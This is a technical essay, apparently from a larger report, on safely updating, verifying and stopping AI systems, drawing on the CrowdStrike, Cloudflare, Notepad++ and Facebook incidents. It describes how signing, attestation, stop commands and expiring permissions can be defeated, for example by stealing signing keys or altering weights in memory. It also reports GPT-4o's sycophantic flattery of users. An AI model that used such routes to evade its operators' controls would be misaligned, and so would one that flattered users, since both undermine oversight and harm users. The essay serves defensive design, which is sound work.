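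CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that by then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Withdrawing the file protected machines that connected later, but it did not fix those that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. About 99% of the usual number of sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the release.

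A small first group would almost certainly have exposed this fault, because each machine with the new file crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of the relevant kind of activity. If CrowdStrike had started with a random 1% of the affected machines and taken the same 78 minutes to react, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since added a canary stage, then progressively wider "rings" with a waiting period after each, and settings that let customers choose when and where they receive the files.

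Sixteen months later, Cloudflare had a similar accident. Its bot detector is a machine-learning model that estimates whether each request to a website comes from a person or a program. The model uses a "feature file", a list of the traits it considers, which Cloudflare regenerated every five minutes and sent to its whole network. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage of 18 November to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC, which made the query that produced the file return duplicate entries. The list grew from its usual 60 or so features to more than 200, the software's limit. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic-routing software failed when it loaded the file, and visitors to many websites saw error pages.

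Customers' sites showed the first errors at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Finding the cause took much longer. Cloudflare was changing the permissions one part of the database at a time, and only the changed parts produced bad files. Every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which is hosted elsewhere, happened to go down as well. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files, and by 14:30 an older file had restored most traffic. The last services recovered at 17:06.

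The database change was released in stages, but this did not limit its reach, because each part of the database could produce a file for the entire network. An AI company could make the same mistake by introducing a new data-cleaning tool gradually while using all the cleaned data to train one set of weights for the whole fleet. The stages have to apply to the file that the machines load.

CrowdStrike's Rapid Response Content is configuration data, not code, as the company stresses, but the sensor's behaviour depends on both. Model weights and system prompts are also data, so an AI company that released only its code in stages would leave out the files that matter most. The company in the sample inventory stages its weights but not its system prompt.

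Three months after the CrowdStrike outage, CISA (2024), the FBI and Australia's cyber security centre recommended that all code and configuration changes pass through defined phases. Cloudflare's outage came a year later. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) says teams staged configuration changes inconsistently because doing so took each team a lot of extra work. The company has now built a shared tool that provides staged release, monitoring and automatic rollback for configuration changes by default.

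### A fault that users liked

On 18 November, some Cloudflare customers were still on an older version of the routing software, which kept running after it loaded the bad file but gave every request a bot score of zero. As a result, customers with rules to block bots turned away many legitimate visitors. An alarm that counted only error pages would have missed this. Many faults in AI models are probably like this, because a model with bad weights can still produce fluent answers on time.

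In April 2025, OpenAI released an update with such a fault to GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause this. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

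Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare it with the old one. This is much like the first stage of a staged release, and the new version passed because users seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

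The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured users' approval, which the new training signal also rewarded. Testing more users would have made the misleading result more precise. A longer test might have helped, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

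The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Because the fault took days to notice, releasing the update in stages an hour apart would have made no real difference.

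OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also concedes that its evaluations won't catch everything. An operator can look for signals that don't depend on users' approval, for example by having reviewers compare old and new answers without knowing which is which. For the robots, it could measure how often a worker has to step in and how closely the robots pass people. These signals accumulate more slowly than crash reports, so new weights may need several days at each stage, while a patch to the serving software might need an hour.

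### Returning to the old version

A machine that has crashed may not be able to receive a correction. A robot that has its previous weights in storage should therefore switch back to them automatically if the new ones don't run properly within, say, ten minutes. Cloudflare now does something similar with configuration. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps the last good one. If it has no good one, it either runs with reduced functions or stops, depending on what engineers chose for that product. Cloudflare's bot detector is set to let traffic through. An AI company should think carefully before copying that setting, because if the unreadable file belonged to a filter for dangerous requests, the model would keep running without the filter.

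The version check that protects against rollback attacks can also block a rollback that the company needs. If version 12 turns out to be faulty, the robots will reject version 11 even when the company sends it. The company can solve this by reissuing the old model under a new version number. Version 13 then contains the same weights as version 11, with newly signed metadata. The robots accept it because 13 is higher than 12, and an attacker without the signing keys can't do the same. This is better than switching off the check, which would also let an attacker send old versions.

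Cloudflare restored its bot detector in November by sending an old file as a new update. Its engineers first stopped the system that was generating the file, because it might have sent out another bad version within five minutes. They then put an earlier good file in the normal distribution queue and restarted the routing software.

Somebody has to approve and sign version 13. Under the thresholds suggested earlier, new weights need approval from three of five approvers, and some may be asleep. The company could require fewer approvals for weights it has already approved, but if this applied to every old version, an intruder with one approver's account might be able to release a version with a known fault. It would be safer to limit the exception to the last version in service before the current one, and to exclude that version if anyone has since found a security problem in it.

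The company also needs to check what else changed. If version 12 included a security fix along with the new weights, version 13 should combine the old weights with the fix. The old weights may also work badly with a newer system prompt. Engineers can find such problems before a release by updating a few test robots from version 11 to 12 and then to a trial version 13. CrowdStrike promised to test rollback, among other improvements, after its outage.

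Engineers may also have trouble reaching the tools they need for a rollback. During Cloudflare's outages, its security systems kept staff out of some of these tools, and some internal systems had failed along with the network. By April 2026 the company had built backup ways to authorise access to 18 key services and practised using them in a drill with more than 200 people.

### Urgent patches and emergency stops

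Stages delay good updates as well as bad ones. In the example with 100,000 robots, 99,000 wait an hour for the update and 90,000 wait a second hour, a total of 189,000 robot-hours. This hardly matters if the update makes the robots slightly better at reading floor markings. But suppose it closes a security hole, and attackers are taking over one in every 1,000 unpatched robots per hour. About 189 robots are then hijacked because of the delay. If the patch has a 1% chance of containing a fault that stops every robot, and staff would notice within 30 minutes, stages would keep a faulty patch from stopping 99,000 robots, which averages out to 990 robots per patch. Staging is still worthwhile unless a hijacked robot does more than about five times as much harm as a stopped one, but it could easily do that much.

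The company can shorten the delay by monitoring the first group more closely. If staff can reliably halt a bad release within 30 minutes, the waits need only be slightly longer than that, and the number of hijacked robots falls by almost half. Waits of ten minutes would be too short, because the whole fleet would have the patch before anyone noticed a fault.

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, while its engineers were urgently protecting customers from a critical flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). They released the protective change gradually, but an internal testing tool couldn't handle it, so they turned the tool off with a kill switch, which sends a command to every server within seconds. The command triggered an error that had gone unnoticed in the code for many years. The outage affected customers who accounted for about 28% of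 the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident after three minutes, and it had fully reversed the change after 25.

The testing tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so nobody needed to turn it off within seconds, but the kill switch sent its commands everywhere at once. Operators should reserve the fast route for urgent messages. Cloudflare's December plan says that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

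An emergency stop is one of the messages that can't wait for a staged release. If a model is helping someone carry out an attack, stopping 1% of its copies and waiting an hour leaves the other 99% running. The operator has to stop every affected copy at once and accept some risk of error. Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*, reports that in November 2026 CrowdStrike launched an "AI Kill Switch" on its own platform that lets security staff halt a particular AI agent or, if necessary, all AI.

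Cloudflare's staff had used their kill switch successfully several times before December. That month they followed the standard procedure, but they applied the switch to a type of rule they had never used it on. An operator can't stage a stop during an emergency, so before one occurs, it should stage the release of the software that carries out the stop command and try the command on a few machines of each type.

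Operators can also restart a system gradually. After Cloudflare restored its feature file on 18 November, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the customer dashboard for about 50 minutes. The operator of the hosted model in the sample inventory could have a similar problem if all 12,000 copies reloaded their weights from the same storage at once.

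## Check what each machine accepts and runs

Even when an operator approves an update carefully and releases it in stages, a machine may install something else if an attacker controls a server along the way. In 2025 this happened to some users of Notepad++, a free text editor popular with programmers.

### An attack on about a dozen machines

The Notepad++ updater got the address of the latest installer from the project's website, then downloaded the installer and ran it. CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), which reproduces the project's own statement, reports that attackers broke into the company hosting the website and redirected update requests from selected users to their own servers, which directed the updater to a malicious installer. The project estimates that the compromise began in June. The hosting company believes the attackers lost access to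 its server on 2 September, when routine maintenance updated the system software. But they still had credentials for its internal services, and could have gone on redirecting requests until 2 December. The project says several researchers suspect a Chinese state-sponsored group.

According to *CVE-2025-15556*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the Notepad++ updater didn't cryptographically verify the update information or the installer. The attackers therefore didn't need to steal a signing key. Version 8.8.9, released on 9 December, verifies the installer's signature and certificate and aborts the update if the check fails (Notepad++, 2025). The project has also begun signing the file that contains the download address, which makes rollback attacks harder.

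Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) identified only about a dozen targeted machines, belonging to a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador, an IT company in Vietnam and a few individuals. Kaspersky could see only machines that run its products, so there may have been more. It first observed a malicious update in late July, but nobody submitted the download address to VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, until late September. The attackers changed their methods about once a month, so a warning based on one month's files could miss the next month's.

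An attack that sends a malicious update to only a few machines is hard to notice because anyone else who downloads the update gets the genuine one. Staged release doesn't help, since the canary group gets the genuine update too and shows no problems. Suppose an attacker sends malicious weights to 12 of the robot company's 100,000 robots. If engineers inspect 1,000 robots at random, they have only an 11% chance of including any of the 12. For an even chance, they would have to inspect about 5,600. They also can't treat every difference between robots as suspicious, because robots run different versions during any staged release.

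### A public list of releases

A signature check would have stopped the Notepad++ attackers, but not someone who can use the signing keys. An insider, a thief or a company under government pressure could sign a special version for one customer, and it would pass even TUF's check for several signatures. A transparency log makes such a version much harder to hide. The company enters the hash of every release in a public log, and each robot installs only files that come with proof of an entry.

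The proof can be short. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until a single root hash remains, which depends on every entry. To check one entry, a robot needs only the other hash in each pair on the path from that entry to the root. For a log with a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Removing or altering an old entry changes the root, so people who have kept earlier roots can detect it.

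The log's operator could still show one robot a different list from everyone else's. Independent witnesses can prevent this by signing the root hash they see, provided the robots accept only roots with enough witness signatures. The company also has to assign someone to compare the log with its record of approved releases, because an attacker who has the keys can add a malicious version to the log, and the robots will install it if nobody reads the log.

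A company can log a release's hash without publishing the model, because the hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. Outsiders can then see that the release exists and whether everyone received it, but they can't examine the model.

### One signature for many files

A large model's weights may fill dozens of files, and the model also needs configuration files and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works with. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing all these files together. The signer makes a manifest that lists each file with its hash, then signs the manifest once. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged.

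If each file has its own signature, someone could combine new weights with an old tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. A single signed manifest that lists the hash of every file prevents this. The receiver checks the manifest's signature and the signer's identity, then recalculates each file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If any hash differs, the check fails.

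The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry group whose members include Google, NVIDIA and Anthropic. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also recommends checking the model immediately after downloading it and again just before loading it from disk into memory. The second check catches changes made while the file was in storage, but it makes every start slower.

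A computer that hashes 2 gigabytes per second takes 500 seconds to hash a 1-terabyte model. If it splits the files into eight equal parts and hashes them in parallel, each at that speed, it takes about 63 seconds, provided the storage can deliver 16 gigabytes per second. Even 500 seconds adds less than 5% to the three hours that the hosted model in the sample inventory takes to reload. A robot with 10 gigabytes of weights would take five seconds at the same speed of 2 gigabytes per second.

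Measured speeds vary widely. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, sequentially. The open-source signing project Sigstore lists 1.8 seconds for verifying a much larger, 14-gigabyte model. Different hash functions and parallel hashing probably explain most of the difference.

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights on the graphics processor after they arrive in its memory. With the common SHA-256 hash, it was between 1.1 and 30 times as fast as an ordinary processor. With SHA-3, which ordinary processors compute slowly, it was up to 269 times as fast. The location of the check may matter more than its speed, because a program that verifies a file on disk and then loads it leaves a short interval in which an attacker can swap the file. Sentry checks the weights after that interval.

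### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs all versions of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for automatic signing on Kaggle, Google's site for models and datasets. The site signed each model at upload in the name of the uploader's account and recorded the signing in a transparency log. Users could then distinguish a model uploaded from Meta's account from an imitation. A hijacked account would still produce valid signatures, but the account's owner might notice them in the log.

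The sites do little to enforce these checks. NVIDIA shows a "Signed" badge but leaves users to verify the files themselves. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* likewise gives users commands for verifying the files, and still calls model signing experimental. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that sites could reject models with invalid signatures or with files missing from the manifest. Until they do, a company that builds on a downloaded model has to enforce the checks in its own pipeline. RAND's recommended controls for weights include hash and signature checks.

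Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed. To fit a model on a laptop, they download a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits and often comes from a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of such copies on Hugging Face. None published enough information for an outsider to repeat the quantization and get an identical file, because none fully described the software environment that produced the copies. The third party can sign the quantized file, but that signature proves only who made it.

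Better records would solve much of this problem. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four collections that disclosed most of their inputs. Using only the published information, they reproduced one. After they added two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched exactly on an x86 processor, the usual type in PCs. Fixing the compiler setting had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they tested. They could not recreate the calibration data that guides the quantization, so the publisher has to supply that file and record its hash. The robot company compresses its own weights, so it can avoid the problem by signing the compressed files that the robots load.

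### Proving what a machine is running

A robot that reports "version 12 installed" may be wrong, or an intruder may have changed its software to report this. Remote attestation gives the operator better evidence, because the report comes from hardware that the robot's ordinary software can't control. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes it as a way to verify a remote system's hardware and software without being physically present. When the operator also uses it to protect the weights, the process has five steps:

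1. The machine measures its software as it starts. Each program hashes the next one before running it, and the chip adds the result to a protected register by calculating new value = hash(old value, hash of next program). Software can't set the register directly, so the final value depends on everything that ran and in what order.
2. The chip holds a secret key that the machine's software can't read. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
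3. A verifier, usually a server that the operator runs, sends the machine a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the register's value and a new public key that the machine has just created.
4. The verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate and the signature. It checks that the random number is the one it sent, since an intruder might otherwise replay an old report. Then it looks up the register's value in a list of approved software.
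5. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts the decryption key for the weights with the machine's new public key. Only that machine can open it, and a machine with unapproved software never gets a key.

Large models run mainly on graphics processors, which also need attestation. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes checking that the processor is a genuine NVIDIA product running in its protected mode.

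If the start-up measurement covers only the software, the operator also needs evidence about the weights. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system whose measured software contains the expected hashes of the weights, tokenizer and configuration, and does not start the model if any of them differs. *Attestable Audit* (2026) instead proposes measured software that hashes the weights it has loaded and includes the result in the signed report. The first method blocks a wrong model on the machine, but every new set of weights needs a new software image. The second lets the operator approve new weights by adding a hash to the verifier's list, but the machine will run a wrong model if nobody checks the report.

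Changing the list of approved software should need as many approvals as releasing new weights. The company also has to keep the list current. If it finds a fault in version 12 but leaves that version on the list, machines running it will keep passing the check. If it removes the version too early, a machine that restarts before updating will get no key and stay off. The same will happen to every machine that restarts while the verifier is down, so the company needs more than one verifier.

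### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The fullest public example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024. iPhones, iPads and Macs use it for AI requests that need a larger model than they can run themselves. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the main aim is to let the servers read these requests while preventing anyone else, including Apple's staff, from doing so. The design also prevents Apple from quietly changing the software that handles the requests.

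Each server runs only code on a list that Apple has signed for that server. A separate security processor loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the server is running. The model's files are protected from alteration in the same way as the code. Apple records measurements of all the code in a public, append-only transparency log, and publishes the software itself within 90 days so that researchers can examine it.

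Before sending a request, the user's device checks the servers' attestation and encrypts the request so that only servers running a release in the log can read it. An intruder who installs unlisted software on a server therefore cannot read the requests. Apple could not read them this way either, unless it also changed the software on people's devices.

Apple also makes it difficult to target one person. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user. The system that assigns requests to servers can't identify the sender, so it can't route a chosen person's requests to a compromised server. The Notepad++ attackers, by contrast, could evidently identify requests from the users they wanted to target.

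The robot company could borrow part of this arrangement by having its robots fetch the list of approved releases anonymously. A compromised download server could not then give one customer a different list. The robots would still have to identify themselves to the director, the online server that assigns weights to each machine, but the director could choose only from the common list.

Apple's strictness has drawbacks. Its servers have no remote login or debugging tools, even for staff dealing with an outage. Cloudflare's engineers had trouble reaching their tools during outages, but Apple's engineers don't have some of theirs at all. Under the 90-day limit, a new release could also be in use for almost three months before outsiders can examine it. They get the finished programs but only part of the source code, which slows their work.

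Other companies have since built similar services. Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025, and Google announced Private AI Compute that November. Both use attestation to establish that a request is going to protected hardware. Attestation is much less common in the services that businesses use to build on AI models. Ansari reports that Google and Amazon rent out protected machines but don't offer attested processing of requests in their main services of this kind, and that OpenAI and Anthropic don't document offering it. Ansari thinks providers could meet a legal requirement for attested processing within two or three years.

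Speed is probably not the main obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites measurements in which NVIDIA's protected mode slowed a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and one with 70 billion hardly at all.

### What the checks miss

Signatures and attestation, like provenance records, can't show that a model behaves well. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic would have passed all these checks, because it was the one OpenAI meant to release.

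Attestation also depends on the chip keeping its key secret. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such hardware, some of which let a person with physical access read protected data or forge reports. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that this protection is designed to resist software attacks, so users have to judge the physical setting separately. Apple takes detailed images of its server components before sealing each machine with a tamper switch, and an outside observer monitors the checks on arrival. The robot company can't guard its robots this way because they stand in customers' warehouses. It should assume that a determined customer could eventually extract the weights, and avoid giving any robot a key that works on the others.

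An attestation report mostly describes how a machine started. If an intruder later exploits a fault in the running software and changes the weights in memory, the files on disk still match the manifest and the start-up measurements stay the same. Apple makes this harder by preventing new code from running after start-up. An operator can also regularly hash the weights in memory or restart machines from checked files. A nightly restart would remove most such changes within a day, though an intruder could repeat the attack after each restart.

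Settings outside the measured set can change without affecting the attestation report. The contents list of Apple's technical guide, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, includes an appendix on services with configuration that an operator can update while the server is running. The system prompt may be the most important such setting for a chatbot. When someone changed Grok's prompt in May 2025, attestation of the weights and software would not have revealed the change.

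Measuring the program that loads the prompt would be more practical than measuring the prompt itself, because each edit to a measured prompt would need a new entry in the verifier's list, and a company with forty product engineers might make several edits a day. If the operator writes that program to reject any prompt without two valid signatures, the attestation report shows that the two-signature rule is in force, whatever the current prompt contains. The program can also enter each prompt's hash in the transparency log, so that even a prompt sent to a single customer would leave a public trace.

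## Make sure a stop command arrives and is genuine

A robot that runs exactly the software its operator approved must still stop when the operator tells it to. A stop command that anyone can send is available in every emergency, but pranksters and saboteurs can send it too. Limiting the command to a few people who must first log in to several systems prevents strangers from abusing it, but if any of those systems is down, the command may fail when the operator needs it. Railways in Poland and the United States have used brake commands that prioritize availability.

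### Brakes that strangers could apply

A radio signal called "radio-stop" sets off the emergency brakes on Polish trains. In August 2023 the signal had no authentication, so trains could not check who had sent it. According to a railway spokesperson cited by the Ukrainian transport portal CFTS, an unauthorised signal halted over 20 trains near Szczecin at about 23:30 on 25 August, and traffic resumed at around 02:00. Wired, quoted in Super Punch's *The “cyberattack” on Poland's railway* (2023), reported that the saboteurs mixed the commands with the Russian national anthem and parts of a speech by Vladimir Putin.

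The Sun Daily's *Unidentified assailants use radio signals to halt Polish trains* (2023) reports that 25 more passenger trains stopped in four regions on the following Tuesday, though all soon moved on. Police arrested two men, aged 24 and 29, whom they accused of using the signal three times that Sunday. According to Notes from Poland (2023), a cybersecurity website described the incidents as most likely a prank. The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* reports that a senior security official blamed supporters of Russia, and that one suspect was allegedly a police officer. Because the signal had no authentication, the railway had no technical way to distinguish between a prank, sabotage and a real emergency.

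The design is this open because someone who sees an obstacle on the line needs every nearby train to brake immediately and has no time to log in. A stationary train is also usually safe, and the railway said passengers were never in danger. The false stops mostly caused delays.

American freight trains have a similar weakness with worse possible consequences. A device on the last car reports to the locomotive by radio and, as SecurityWeek explains, can also receive commands to apply the rear brakes. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, an advisory first issued in July 2025, warns that the link's authentication is weak. An attacker could exploit this to stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail. CISA knew of no attack that had used the weakness, and it noted that nobody could exploit it remotely.

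A researcher reported the flaw in 2012, and the industry plans to introduce a replacement by 2027, according to Particle.news' *CISA Issues CVE for Freight Train Braking Flaw*. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says that the weakness is in the shared standard and that no software fix is planned. An AI company can patch its own servers much faster, but if it sells robots whose stop receivers can't check signatures, it may have to replace every receiver by hand.

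Checking the signature on a stop command adds little risk that the command will fail, because the robot already has the public key it needs and the check takes a fraction of a second. The greater risk is a failure in something needed to send the command, such as the login page, the approval tool or the signing service. The company can avoid most of this risk by signing a stop command in advance and locking it in a safe near the duty desk. In an emergency, somebody only has to transmit it. The command should contain a serial number that each robot accepts only once, because an intruder who recorded a genuine stop could otherwise repeat it after every restart. A serial number is better here than an expiry date, since a robot with a wrong clock might reject a valid command.

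The more machines a stop command can reach, the more authentication it needs. A red button on a robot needs none, because the person pressing it is beside the robot and can stop only that one. Poland's train-stop signal also had no authentication, but it could stop every train within range. A command that reaches 100,000 robots needs a signature, and the company must decide separately how many people have to approve it.

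### A route that does not depend on the system

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers lost access to the tools they needed to repair the company's network. Facebook (2021) explains that during routine maintenance, somebody ran a command meant to assess the capacity of the backbone network that links its data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres, and a bug prevented an auditing tool from blocking it.

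An automatic safety measure then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run servers that translate its web names into network addresses. When one of these sites can't reach the data centres, it treats its own connection as faulty and withdraws from the internet. This works well if one site has a problem, because others take over. That day every site lost contact and withdrew, so nobody could look up Facebook's addresses, even though the servers that held them were still running.

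Many of the engineers' repair tools depended on the same addresses. Facebook's separate "out-of-band" connection, meant for managing its equipment when the main network was down, also failed. The company had to send people to the data centres, where strict security slowed their entry and made the machines hard to modify. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) adds that employees lost their email and internal messaging, and that some could not enter their offices because their digital badges had stopped working.

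Facebook's engineers were trying to restore a service, but they would have had the same trouble trying to stop one. If a hosted model were running a harmful task inside a disconnected data centre, the operator's stop command could not reach it. Customers couldn't reach the model either, but an agent already working on a task might carry on. So the stop command needs a route that still works when the model, its servers and the company's ordinary network don't. The table lists what this would mean for the hosted model with 12,000 copies.

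| What the stop needs | A dependency that could defeat it | An independent alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The company-wide login service, which may be down or under an intruder's control | Keys on separate devices, which the stop service checks itself |
| Network | The company network, or the one that carries customers' requests | A line from another carrier to the management equipment in each data centre |
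| Staff contacts | Company chat, email and online directory | A printed list of duty phone numbers, including the cloud operators' |
| Physical means | Doors and power controls that work only over the network | A named person near each site, with a working key and permission to cut the power |

The telephone route also needs authentication. If a cloud operator shuts down 4,000 copies whenever a caller sounds urgent, the route has roughly the same weakness as Poland's signal. The operator could call back on a number agreed in advance, or require a code phrase that both sides keep on paper. The company should also check from outside that the stop has worked by sending the model ordinary requests over a home internet connection, because the monitoring page may have failed too.

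Two routes for a stop command are more likely to fail together if they share a service. Suppose the command needs the login service, the approval tool, the signing service and the network, and each works 99.5% of the time. If their faults are independent, the command fails about 2% of the time. Adding a second route with four separate, equally reliable services reduces this to 0.04%. If both routes use the same login service, the figure is 0.52%, or 13 times as high. The risk is higher still during an intrusion, since the login service is one of the first things an intruder would try to control.

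Facebook's own security was its main obstacle on site. The company still thought better everyday protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That choice is reasonable for a social network trying to come back online, but less so for an emergency stop, where the delay could let the harm continue. A company might therefore relax the rules for people who only need to cut the power and keep them strict for anyone who wants to change a server.

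### Permissions that run out

Expiring licences let an operator stop servers without a stop command having to reach them. The operator gives each server a signed licence to run for a limited time, and the server keeps requesting a new one. If the operator refuses, the server stops when its current licence runs out. With ten-minute licences, the whole fleet stops within ten minutes once the operator refuses all renewals, even if no command can reach any server.

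When a model needs renewed permission to keep running, an attacker who cuts the connection stops it, whereas blocking a stop command would keep it running. This makes cutting the connection very useful for sabotage. An attacker who wants to keep the model running could instead steal the key that signs the permissions and renew them indefinitely.

Accidental faults are a more common problem. If the renewal service is down for longer than a server's remaining permission, the server stops even though nobody wanted it to. Suppose each permission lasts for a time *L* and servers renew it halfway through. When an outage begins, each server has between *L*/2 and *L* left. An outage shorter than *L*/2 stops no servers, one longer than *L* stops all of them, and one in between stops some.

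A hypothetical renewal service has many two-minute outages, five 15-minute outages a year, one 90-minute outage a year, one ten-hour outage every five years and one three-day outage every fifty years.

| Permission lasts | Longest wait after a refusal | False stops of the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 6.2 a year |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1.2 a year |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | About one every 4.5 years |
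| 24 hours | 24 hours | One every 50 years |

The company probably won't rely on permissions alone, but will also have an ordinary stop command. Suppose that command fails 2% of the time and the company needs to stop the model once a year. Shortening the permission from 24 hours to four then prevents up to 20 hours of unwanted running in 2% of emergencies, an average of 0.4 hours a year, and adds 0.2 false stops a year. This is worthwhile if an hour of unwanted running does at least half as much harm as a false stop. Going from four hours to one prevents at most another 0.06 hours a year and adds a whole false stop, so an hour of unwanted running would have to be about 17 times as harmful as a false stop. To justify going from one hour to ten minutes, it would have to be about 300 times as harmful.

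These ratios depend heavily on the 2%. If the company expects an opponent who can block every stop command, it can stop the model only by letting the permission expire. Shortening the permission from four hours to one then saves up to three hours per emergency, and the ratio falls from 17 to one third. A company worried mainly about ordinary faults can choose a permission of several hours, but one that fears losing control of the machines has good reason to choose a shorter one and accept more false stops.

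A few design choices make false stops less damaging. The company can run renewal servers in several places and raise an alarm as soon as a renewal fails, while the fleet's permissions still have at least half their time left. When a permission lapses, a server can stop answering but keep the weights in memory. In a 15-minute outage, a fleet with ten-minute permissions would then stop answering for five to ten minutes. If the servers deleted the weights from memory, reloading them would take another three hours.

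Frequent renewal lets staff discover a renewal failure sooner than they would with a ten-year certificate like the one that disabled Google's Chromecasts. If a four-hour permission stops renewing, they will notice within hours.

The software that runs the model has to enforce the permission. An intruder who controls a server could remove the check or set the clock back. The operator can reduce the first danger by putting the check in software covered by remote attestation, and the second by using a secure source of time, as in Uptane.

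### Off-switches inside chips

Some researchers want to build expiring permissions into AI chips, mostly for governments to use on chips that have been smuggled or stolen. RAND researchers, among others, have studied offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a valid licence but doesn't need a permanent internet connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) presents this as a future option if the risks of AI development come to warrant it, or when dealing with less trusted actors. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, sketched a security module for data-centre chips that would block a chip unless its firmware (its built-in software) and any required licence were up to date.

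A firmware-only version could be ready soonest. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that existing chips could support one within a year if they can verify their firmware, block old versions and store data securely. Public documents suggest that NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has these features. Someone with physical access and expensive equipment might still defeat the lock, though doing so reliably on thousands of chips could be difficult.

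Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a stronger version that spreads thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit controls a minor but essential operation, such as routing data, and works as a dead man's switch, a device that stops a machine unless someone actively keeps it running. Petrie chose this approach because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

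Each circuit starts with an allowance of zero when the chip is switched on, and generates a random number. The chip's owner passes this number to whoever issues the licences. The issuer signs a licence for that number, and the circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance. Each operation uses one unit of the allowance, and at zero the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work. An old licence doesn't work because it doesn't match the new random number. The circuit counts operations instead of hours, so it doesn't need a clock.

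An attacker normally needs to find only one weak point, but the many copies are meant to force them to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that each circuit would take about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy about 0.5% of an H100, which has 80 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a feasibility review from April 2026, describes 40,000 transistors per circuit as tight once designers add the usual protections against tampering. Even at five times the size, 10,000 circuits would take up only 2.5% of the chip.

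Petrie suggests granting permission through licences that last for days, so that the issuer has time to restore communication after a network failure, if necessary by satellite or by physically carrying a storage device to the chips. Licences of that length are suitable for keeping stolen chips from running for months, but they expire much too late to stop a model that is helping someone carry out an attack the same day.

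As of 2026, the embedded switch is still only a published design. American legislators have considered narrower measures. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill that would require high-performance chips to have security mechanisms, such as export certificates and periodic location checks, before export.

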